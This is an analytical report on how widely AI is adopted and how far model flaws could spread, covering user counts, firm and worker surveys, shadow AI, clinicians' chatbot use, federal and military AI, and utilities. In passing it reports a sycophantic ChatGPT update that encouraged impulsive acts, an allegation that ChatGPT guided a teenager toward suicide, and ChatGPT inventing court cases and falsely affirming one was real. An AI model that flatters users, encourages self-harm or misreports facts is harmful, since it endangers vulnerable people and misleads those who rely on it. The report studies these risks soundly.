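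Health use is also deepening. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that users in the United States could connect their medical records and Apple Health data. A person who does this still counts as one weekly user, but may now ask about their own test results instead of general questions.

### People at risk and people harmed

OpenAI's mental health figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused suicidal thoughts in the 1.2 million people they cover. People have such thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some will mention them to ChatGPT because they mention most things to it. To find out whether ChatGPT is a cause, researchers would need to know how common these thoughts would have been among the same people without it, and OpenAI's estimates don't include that comparison.

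A good reply from ChatGPT might persuade someone considering suicide to call a friend or a crisis line, a bland one might make no difference, and a bad one might encourage the person to go ahead. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided their teenager to take his own life. If bad replies made matters worse for one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million, that would be 1,200 people a week, and one in 100 would be 12,000. We can't tell from the count of people at risk which figure is closer to the truth, or whether both are far too high.

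OpenAI's safety tests don't supply the missing number either. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that an update reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad responses remain. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports error rates, but from tests that OpenAI built around difficult cases its models were handling badly. OpenAI warns that these rates don't represent ordinary use, so multiplying them by 1.2 million would be meaningless.

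We also cannot multiply the weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly one, because someone who is suicidal for three months may be counted every week, or about 13 times.

ChatGPT has so many users that a flaw in how it responds to those who are suicidal could affect over a million vulnerable people in a week, even though they make up only about one user in 670. The sycophantic update of April 2025, which encouraged impulsive acts, would have been especially dangerous for this group.

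### How far a user count can take us

If a flaw affects only ChatGPT, the number of weekly users is a rough upper limit on how many people could encounter it directly in a given week. This limit is far too high for most flaws, because most users never ask the question that triggers the problem. It is also too high if the flaw is in only one of ChatGPT's models. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a version of GPT-5.6 called Sol and free users a version called Luna. Only a small minority of ChatGPT's users would have been exposed to a flaw in Sol alone.

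The weekly user count can also be too low as a limit on how many people a flaw could reach. More people use ChatGPT over a month than in any single week, so a flaw that lasts a month can expose more people than the weekly count includes. If the same model runs inside other companies' products, their users need to be included too.

A user count doesn't measure how severe a flaw's effects could be, because it counts a person choosing a film the same as a person deciding how many pills to take. Data on what people ask can help estimate severity, but OpenAI's categories group health questions with questions about fitness and beauty.

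Headline user counts don't include indirect exposure. The patients in the heart drug example would be counted as weekly users only if they used the chatbot themselves.

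## Why do surveys find more workers than firms using AI?

Whether a hospital's patients are exposed to a flaw depends on what the hospital and its staff use, which ChatGPT's user counts can't show. Surveys of firms and workers are a better source, but in the United States their results seem to contradict each other. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note published by the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025:

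| Result | What it measures | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms that use AI | About 20,000 businesses every two weeks |
| 41% | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 5,000 to 6,000 working-age adults |
| 78% | Workers whose firm uses AI | 1,032 business executives |
| 54% | Workers whose firm uses language models | The same executives |

Much of the difference between the worker and firm surveys comes from how the researchers counted and what they asked. It is also partly true that workers have taken up AI much faster than their employers, and that employers don't know what their staff are doing.

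The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau asks each business whether it used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks, and a plumber with one employee counts as much as a national supermarket chain.

The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Someone who uses ChatGPT at work once a month can answer yes.

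The other two figures come from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty. Executives say which of seven kinds of AI their firm uses, and the list includes robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as language models. The researchers weight each firm by its number of employees. If a firm of 5,000 people uses a language model in one department, all 5,000 count towards the 54%. Allen therefore treats this survey as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

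### How weighting changes the result

Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Ten are large, with 270 workers each, and 90 are small, with 20 workers each. All the large firms use AI and none of the small ones do. Two thirds of the workers at the large firms use it themselves.

A survey of firms would find that 10% use AI. Weighting that survey by employment would raise the figure to 60%, because the large firms employ 2,700 of the 4,500 workers. A survey of workers would find that 1,800 of them, or 40%, use AI. All three results are correct, and they differ even though no employee has hidden their AI use from an employer.

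The American economy is even more lopsided. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56% of jobs, while firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but provide only 27% of jobs. Allen thinks the different mix of firms in the two business surveys probably explains a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%.

Later work by Census Bureau researchers suggests that weighting explains less than that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 businesses' answers to extra AI questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. The share using AI was 18% when each firm counted equally and 32% when firms were weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' figure.

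Real small firms also differ from the ones in the invented economy. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a 2026 survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling firm Ipsos, in which half of small-business workers used AI at work. But according to Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026), only 17% of firms with fewer than 20 employees told the Census Bureau that they used it. The Chamber's definition of a small business probably includes much larger firms, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a few very large employers can't be the main cause of a gap this wide among small ones.

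### How the question changes the result

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's reasons for changing the question. Some respondents thought it didn't apply to them because they didn't think their business produced anything. Others answered no, then mentioned in interviews that they used AI for hiring or accounting, or had it inside other software.

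When the Bureau began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions", reported use rose from about 10% to 17% within a few weeks, too quickly for actual use to have nearly doubled. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 159% for manufacturers, compared with 47% for professional services such as law and accounting. Presumably many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

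The new wording also widened the gap between the employment-weighted and unweighted rates. Under the old question, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated an employment-weighted rate of 11%, barely above the unweighted 10%. Under the new one, the figures are 32% and 18%. The old question seems to have missed much of the AI use, especially at large firms.

The European Union's survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Bick, Blandin, Deming and two colleagues use this survey to estimate how much AI use the old American question missed. Among European firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share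 using it in production.

In early 2025, 7% of American firms said they used AI in production. The economists predicted from the European pattern that 34% used it for some purpose, and concluded that the disconnect between workers and firms was "mostly illusory".

Their numbers don't fully support that conclusion. When the Census Bureau asked its broader question, it got 17%, half of what the economists had predicted. By October 2025 the production figure had reached 10%, and the same method predicts 45% from that. The economists suggest that more people say yes to a list of technologies than to a general question about AI. This is plausible, since a manager may not think of speech recognition as AI until it appears on a list, but it is not yet clear how much of the remaining gap this explains.

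The Atlanta Fed's list may have raised the executives' figure in the same way. It also counts some technology that a chatbot flaw wouldn't affect, so a firm whose only AI is a warehouse robot counts as an AI user even though it isn't exposed to a language model's errors. For the flaws discussed here, the 54% figure is more useful than the 78%.

### Do firms know what their workers use?

The person who fills in the Census form may not know what happens in other departments. In late 2025, 10–11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Even if all of those businesses did, the share of businesses using AI would rise only to about 29%, and Allen doubts that this is the main cause of the gap.

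But respondents can also be wrong without realising it. Bonney and colleagues report that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which accounted for 41% of employment. TechInformed points out that firms, not their employees, gave these answers.

The second figure happens to match the 41% of workers who say they use generative AI, but the two measure different things. If all of those workers were at firms with 41% of all jobs, every person at those firms would have to use it. That is very unlikely, since *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of workers in most occupations use it.

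The most likely explanation is that many of the people who answer for firms don't know about, or don't report, their workers' use of AI. But the two surveys aren't perfectly comparable. The survey of workers presumably includes government employees, whom the Census Bureau's business survey leaves out. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the Bureau's extra questions, and those that did may not be typical.

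Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used AI at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms counted as adopters, so at least about 5% of firms had workers using AI without the firm having adopted it. The true share must be higher, because some adopting firms reported no use by workers. Employees at the firms that hadn't adopted AI weren't necessarily using it without approval. A manager may know that an assistant edits letters with ChatGPT and not think of it as the firm's use of AI.

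Executives should know more about their firms than whoever fills in a form, but they aren't heavy users of AI themselves. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports on a study of executives in four countries that includes the American survey. The executives used AI for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it.

Executives may also say what they think sounds good. Allen suggests that respondents may have been reluctant to admit using AI soon after ChatGPT came out, when companies were worried about security. Now senior leaders may feel pressure to show that they are using it to become more efficient, which would inflate the 78%. Allen doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

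### How much work involves AI?

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI had reached 19.8% by 3 May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees it was 37%. Use had grown since December among firms with 20 or more employees, but not significantly among smaller ones. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail.

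Most adopters use AI in a small part of the business. The Bureau's extra questions covered 15 functions, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Bonney and colleagues found that production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. A flaw that spoils an advert usually does less harm than one that stops a delivery, so this pattern limits the damage for now.

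Two thirds of firms used AI only to help people with their tasks. But Garcia Luna reports that at 10% of AI-using firms, AI had taken over tasks from employees. Most of these firms replaced only a few tasks. Even so, a wrong output is more likely to go unnoticed there, because the person who used to do the work may no longer be looking at it.

Individual workers mostly use AI lightly too. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, 35% had used it in the previous week, and only 12% had used it every day. A mid-2025 Gallup survey put daily use at 8%.

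Estimates of the share of work hours that involve AI are lower still. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) estimated that generative AI assisted with between 1% and 5% of all American work hours in late 2024. According to TechInformed, St. Louis Fed economists estimated that 43% of workers used AI on the job in January and February 2026, for 5.2% of all work hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, the average user has AI's help for about 12% of the time, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week.

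Workers also estimate that AI saves them time, with the total rising from 1.62% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.16% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). Few people time themselves with and without a chatbot, so these estimates may be inaccurate.

Surveys disagree on whether AI use at work is still growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that Gallup and Bick's team both find continued growth towards 50% of workers, while another recent survey shows a fall.

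The number of hours people spend using AI is a poor guide to how much harm it can cause. A copywriter may use a chatbot all afternoon with little at risk beyond the quality of a brochure, while the doctor in the heart drug example could harm a patient by relying on a wrong dose that took a few seconds to look up.

### What the gap means for a flaw

Worker surveys show how many people encounter a model at work, which helps estimate the number of people exposed in the formula for weekly harm. Firm surveys come closer to showing whether a firm has decided to rely on AI, but a firm can answer yes because one team drafts adverts with it. Neither survey measures integration depth, which includes what the AI may do without a person's approval and whether the work could continue if it failed.

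The heart drug flaw could reach two hospitals in different ways. At the first, doctors look up doses in ChatGPT on their own initiative. They would tell a survey of workers that they use AI, while the hospital might tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't. The second hospital has the software that orders drugs without human review. It would count as an adopter, but it could truthfully report that no worker uses AI for that task. The second hospital is far more dangerous, and a survey of workers could miss it. Some of the firms that reported adoption without worker use may have systems like this, though others may have something as ordinary as a fraud filter.

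A few surveys of small businesses include more direct questions about how much authority AI has and how much people depend on it. In the Chamber Foundation's survey, 64% of workers who used AI said they used it mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, while only 6% used it to automate work with minimal human involvement.

In another Chamber survey, however, 75% of small businesses with AI said that limiting their access would hurt their bottom line, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby, and "hurt" could mean anything from a slight loss to closure, so this is weak evidence that these businesses have no fallback.

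Goldman Sachs asked 2,473 business owners who had been through its American training programme how far they had integrated AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used it but only 15% had fully integrated it into core operations. About 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. The owners surveyed aren't typical of small-business owners, and they each decided for themselves what "fully integrated" meant.

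## What happens when employees use chatbots their employer has not approved?

When a business has no policy on AI, employees tend to decide for themselves whether to use it. Many people call the use of AI tools without an employer's approval "shadow AI". Shadow AI can expose an organisation, and the people who depend on it, to flaws in a consumer chatbot that the organisation never chose to adopt.

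### How a wrong answer gets into an organisation's work

In the earlier example of the hospital where doctors look up doses in ChatGPT on their own initiative, a doctor might describe a patient to the chatbot on her phone, read a maximum dose that is ten times too high, and type it into the hospital's ordering system. The order would show her name, the drug and the dose, but not that a model supplied the number. A pharmacist who noticed the error would probably assume that she mistyped.

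If the hospital had bought a dosing tool instead, it could first have tested the tool on past cases with known correct doses. A log would have recorded each question and answer. With version control, the hospital would have known which version of the model was running on a given day, and could have held back an update until someone had tested it. The tool would also have been on the hospital's list of systems, so staff would have known where to look if the developer announced a flaw.

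The hospital has none of these safeguards for the chatbot on the doctor's phone. Suppose OpenAI announces that its model has been recommending wrong doses for a month. The hospital checks its software list, finds no OpenAI product and concludes that its patients are safe. The doctor's conversations may still be in her personal account, but the hospital can't search it.

In the formula for weekly harm, unsanctioned use mainly adds to the number of people exposed, and it can make a flaw last longer. It also weakens the protection that organisations get from choosing different suppliers. If ten hospitals buy tools from ten developers, but doctors at all ten look up doses in ChatGPT, one ChatGPT flaw can reach all ten hospitals in the same week.

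### Leaks and wrong answers

Public discussion of shadow AI is mostly about confidential data leaking. In the best-known early case, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023, soon after the company's chip division allowed staff to use it. Samsung then banned such tools from its devices. In January 2026, Politico reported that the acting head of CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents weren't classified, but the uploads set off automatic security alerts.

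The people in both cases had permission to use a chatbot, but such permission doesn't settle what they may type into it. Samsung had allowed ChatGPT, and the CISA chief had obtained an exception to a block that applied to other staff.

Many surveys of shadow AI focus on data leaks and come from companies that sell protection against them. For example, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by the security company BlackFog, which linked unapproved tools to data leakage and weak oversight.

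A leak can happen even if the model works perfectly. Wrong answers matter more for the spread of a flaw, because the same error can reach thousands of workplaces at once. The two harms also need different safeguards. The alerts that caught the CISA uploads were set up to detect outgoing documents, so they would have missed a general question about a drug's maximum dose.

Leaving details out of a question to prevent leaks can make a chatbot's answer worse. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) describes a test by Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference tools. He asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat a hypothetical patient with a urinary tract infection, deliberately omitting that she was pregnant. The chatbot recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus. A doctor who removes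 details to protect a patient's privacy could get a bad answer for the same reason.

Courts provide the clearest public record of chatbots' wrong answers getting into employees' work. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since collected many hundreds of decisions from around the world that deal with material AI invented.

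His database doesn't measure unsanctioned use at work, because many of the people in it were representing themselves rather than working for an employer, and some lawyers' firms may have approved the tool. It also includes only errors that were discovered. Invented cases are unusually easy to catch because the other side has good reason to look up every citation, and a real case would be in the legal databases. Few other workplaces have an opponent who checks the work so carefully, so similar errors in a budget or a safety report could go unnoticed for much longer.

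### How common is it?

The largest academic survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The University of Melbourne team, partly funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

Fifty-eight percent of the employees said they regularly and intentionally used AI at work, and most used free public tools such as ChatGPT instead of ones their employer provided. Almost half admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and to uploading sensitive information, such as financial or customer data, to public tools. Only two in five said their employer had a policy on generative AI, so some of those who admitted breaking policies had presumably broken more general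 rules, such as those on confidential data.

Unlike most surveys, this one also asked about mistakes caused by AI. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Over half also said they had avoided revealing that they used AI and had presented its output as their own, which would make it hard for an employer to trace those mistakes to a model.

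These figures count people who do such things, whether once or every day, and cover both approved and unapproved tools. They are fairly old, because the team began the survey in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

For Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a more recent American survey, Ipsos questioned 1,106 employed adults in July 2026, drawn from a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling addresses. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, though they may have checked some of those outputs thoroughly and found nothing to correct. But 20% of workers said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, which removes a person who might have noticed an error.

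Surveys with direct questions about unapproved tools have very different results. MarketingProfs reports on a survey by the security news site Cyber News, HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers one by the computer maker Lenovo, and HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes an online poll.

| Who answered | When | What counted | Share | Reported by |
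|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,003 employed Americans | August 2025 | Using tools the employer hasn't approved | 59% | MarketingProfs |
| 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | December 2025 to January 2026 | Using AI without oversight from the IT department | Up to a third | HRD |
| 1,020 employees | May 2026 | Using AI tools they found themselves | 76% | HRD |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread. Someone can find a tool on their own and still have their employer's approval to use it, so the 76% must include some approved use. Workers may also not know the rules. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved, and only 21% said they had ever been warned about AI policy.

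In the Cyber News survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools themselves. A manager's tacit support may protect an employee from punishment, but it doesn't give the organisation a log or a list of systems to check.

According to Fortune (2025), a widely quoted MIT study found that only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. The study was based on interviews with people from 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, a small sample for a claim about companies in general. A company could also count towards the 90% if only a few of its employees regularly used personal tools.

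### What do doctors use chatbots for?

Medicine is where unsanctioned use could do some of the worst harm, and the best-known figures for it are 76% and 12%.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argues that doctors have mostly adopted ChatGPT without going through their institutions. A hospital that wants software like Epic's sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay for it, connect it to its systems and train its doctors, while a doctor can use ChatGPT without any of these steps.

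The 76% appears to come from a 2024 poll by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for physicians. epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024) gives the sample as 107 physicians. The American Hospital Association notes that only physicians who already used general-purpose language models could take part, so the 76% is the share of those users who used the models in clinical decisions. If a third of all doctors used such models at the time, about 25% of all doctors would have used them in clinical decisions.

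The poll also found that 97% of these doctors vetted the answers in some way. Three quarters used clinical decision software, 60% used Google and peer-reviewed studies, and nearly half asked colleagues. However, the doctors reported this themselves, and "some vetting" may not mean checking every answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a lower figure in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they write that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. They consider this use well founded, because even an unreliable model can help a doctor find errors.

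The 12% comes from an American Medical Association (AMA) survey that asked 1,183 physicians which uses of AI they currently incorporated into their practice. The category was "assistive diagnosis", which could include software that reads scans as well as chatbots. But a doctor who occasionally checks something on her phone may not count that as part of her practice. The 12% is therefore a poor measure of unsanctioned chatbot use and could be too high or too low.

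Newer figures are higher, but nowhere near 76%. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives these results from January and February 2026:

| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
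| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

In the report, 72% of physicians used at least one AI tool. The headline claim of over 80% is too high because it includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.

An international survey by the publisher Elsevier fits the lower figures. The survey covered 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries, according to FOX 13's *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds*. Most of those who used AI relied on general tools such as ChatGPT, but fewer than one in five clinicians used AI to support clinical decisions.

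Much medical use is paperwork, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but the fastest growth in the AMA's figures is in summaries of research and standards of care, which are harder to classify. A doctor may read a summary out of general interest or use it to choose a treatment. If it gives the wrong maximum dose, it could harm a patient even though nobody asked the model for a diagnosis.

The two sides also agree more than one would expect from their numbers. The AI Futures Project says that a doctor on its team and a growing number of his colleagues often ask a model to check a treatment plan for problems. This is the kind of second opinion Narayanan and Kapoor defend. If the model misses a problem, the patient is no worse off than without it, unless the doctor has become less careful because she expects it to catch mistakes. Looking up a dose before deciding is riskier, since a wrong number may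 go straight into the order. Neither the 76% nor the 12% measures how often doctors use chatbots in each way.

### Are approved tools replacing unapproved ones?

Surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that much workplace AI use happened without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. Allen doubts that such use still explains much of the gap between worker and firm surveys, because executives themselves now report high rates of adoption. He adds that unapproved use may still be a real problem for organisations.

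In Epoch AI's March 2026 survey, *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), 76% of employed AI users whose employer paid for a subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own and 38% of those on free versions. Employers may be drawing work into approved accounts, but they may also be buying subscriptions for the people who already used AI most.

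But many employees seem to use their own tools even when their employer supplies something better than the free public ones. In the May 2026 poll, 76% of employees used tools they had found themselves, and 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Even if all of that 52% used their own tools, so did another 24% of employees, or half of everyone else.

Many hospitals have also not made clear to staff which AI tools they may use. Doximity, a professional network for physicians, found that 47% of those it surveyed called their institution's process for AI decisions "still evolving", while only 8% said it was clear and that they understood the rules. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for the institution's own. That concern may push doctors towards approved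 tools. If the approved chatbot runs on the same flawed model as an unapproved one, the doctor will still see the wrong dose, but the hospital will have a record of who else saw it.

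## How far has AI entered critical infrastructure, government and high-stakes decisions?

When a hospital approves a chatbot, it settles which tool its doctors may use but not how much authority the tool has. Official records of AI use seldom measure authority directly, but most of the uses they describe fit one of four levels of depth:

| Level | What the AI does | What stands between an error and harm | Heart drug example |
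|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistance | Drafts, summarises or searches | Someone reads the result and usually edits it | A chatbot summarises a meeting about drug supplies |
| Advice | Scores, ranks or recommends | A person makes the decision | A doctor asks for the maximum dose |
| Reversible decision | Decides, but a person can undo it | Someone has to notice in time | Software orders the dose, and a pharmacist can cancel it |
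| Direct action | Acts on people or machinery at once | Only the limits built into the system | Software orders the dose, and nobody reviews it |

The levels describe what the AI may do, not how much is at stake. Advice about where to drop a bomb is more dangerous than a thermostat that acts on its own. A system can also move down the table without any change to its software if the person who should check its output stops reading it.

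Many official counts combine two kinds of AI that have different flaws. Older machine learning trains a model for one task, such as estimating whether a card payment is fraudulent. Generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots, produces text, images or code, and a few of these models are used for a huge range of tasks. A flaw in the model behind ChatGPT doesn't affect a bank's fraud-detection model.

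### What do American federal agencies use AI for?

The White House Office of Management and Budget publishes a yearly inventory of federal agencies' AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611, up 105% from 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024 rather than Government Executive's figure of 1,757. The two probably used different versions of the 2024 inventory.

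Some of the growth in disclosed government AI use comes from broader reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's disclosed uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects. Without NASA, the rise from the larger 2024 total is about 50%.

Roughly a third of the uses were in operation. Nearly 60% of uses with a known status were pilots or still in preparation, and agencies had already retired about 9% of the total.

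Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. A use counts if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with serious effects on people. This covers the two deepest levels of the table and perhaps some advice that officials nearly always follow, but not advice they weigh against other evidence. Agencies would normally presume another 110 uses to be high-impact but decided they weren't, often because the AI's output wasn't the principal basis.

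Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but not as high-impact in 2025. Some help FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. An agent still decides what to do about each threat, but if the AI wrongly ranks a serious one last, the agent may never get to it, and nobody will know that the advice was bad. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

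Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, shows how much authority an advisory system can have. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the agency that runs it receives 4 to 5 million claims a day, has about 500 fraud investigators, and uses about 250 models daily to flag suspicious bills. That is 8,000 to 10,000 daily claims per investigator, so investigators can check the claims the models flag but only a tiny fraction of the rest.

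At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a system called Automated Decision Support helped cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. The department reported that it decided 94% of individual issues correctly, but only 83% of whole claims. Independent errors would produce that gap if a typical claim had three issues, since 0.94³ is about 0.83. The figures cover people and software combined, so they don't show whether automation has changed the error rate.

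More than 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies had in operation lacked some of the information OMB requires about testing, monitoring or appeals. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it, but FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI hadn't completed any of the risk requirements for the nine high-impact uses it disclosed in January 2026.

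The inventory leaves out some of the shallowest and deepest uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial products without listing each use, unless a use is high-impact. Drafting letters with a chatbot may not be listed, for example. The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

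### Chatbots and targeting in government

In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, agreed to deals in which OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 for a year's access to their chatbots and Google charged each agency 47 cents. FedScoop reports that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot that year. FedTech, citing the Government Accountability Office, reports that the number of generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose ninefold between 2023 and 2024.

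The Pentagon has adopted AI even faster. Early in 2025, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. In December 2025, it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that the site had over a million users within two months. Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026) quotes an official as saying in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them almost every day.

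A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another senior official. The two claims can't both be right as stated, because a website can't have more users in one week than it has had in total. By either figure, over half of the institution began using generative AI in less than ten months.

Much of this use is office assistance. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists the tasks OpenAI had in mind, including summarising policy documents, drafting contracts and preparing compliance checklists, all of it unclassified. But staff have also used GenAI.mil to build 100,000 agents (programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own). The Pentagon also plans to offer the same models on its secret and top-secret networks.

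The Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the Pentagon, is much closer to the use of force. It combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, and picks out possible targets. Defense officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

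Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. On that account, Maven only gives advice. Many teams presumably worked at the same time, so we can't infer from the three-minute average how carefully anyone checked a given target, and nobody can reverse the result if they didn't check.

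Maven also combines the two kinds of AI. It grew out of a 2017 project to label drone images, a typical task for older machine learning, and now uses Anthropic's Claude too. A flaw in a model that the public uses for homework and recipes could therefore affect military intelligence, though the military may run a different version with different instructions.

British data are older but show a similar pattern. In autumn 2023, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for only one or two uses, while 70% were piloting or planning it. A year later, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot for three months and reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, mostly on office tasks such as drafting and summarising.

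### Power, water and industrial control

There is no public count of how many American power or water companies use AI, or of what they let it control. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered the companies it oversees to file a complete inventory of their AI use, because "the actual extent and scope" of that use "remains unclear" (Utility Dive, 2026). Outside researchers presumably know less than the regulator, which has legal powers over these companies.

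The best official description of AI in critical infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with the FBI, the National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from six other countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes, such as the controllers that open a dam's gates. The guidance sorts it into layers, from sensors and motors at the bottom, through control rooms, to the company's office network at the top.

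The lower layers typically use older machine learning. Some controllers run small models that detect unusual readings or balance loads, and control-room software may predict when a pump will need repair. Language models are typically used in the office layers, where they may analyse data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners describe where each kind of AI tends to be used but give no figures on how common either is.

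They advise, in voluntary guidance, that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control. Otherwise a problem may grow before anyone notices it, and staff who rely on AI for years may forget how to run the plant without it. They also warn that tighter coupling between automated actions raises the risk of cascading failure, the danger Perrow described.

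A utility can also acquire AI without choosing to, because equipment makers increasingly build it into their devices. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners therefore suggest that buyers demand details of any built-in AI, a way to turn it off, and notice when the vendor learns that it can give improper advice. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* uses public information to review the AI features that vendors offer in grid-control software. Such a review can't show how many utilities use those features.

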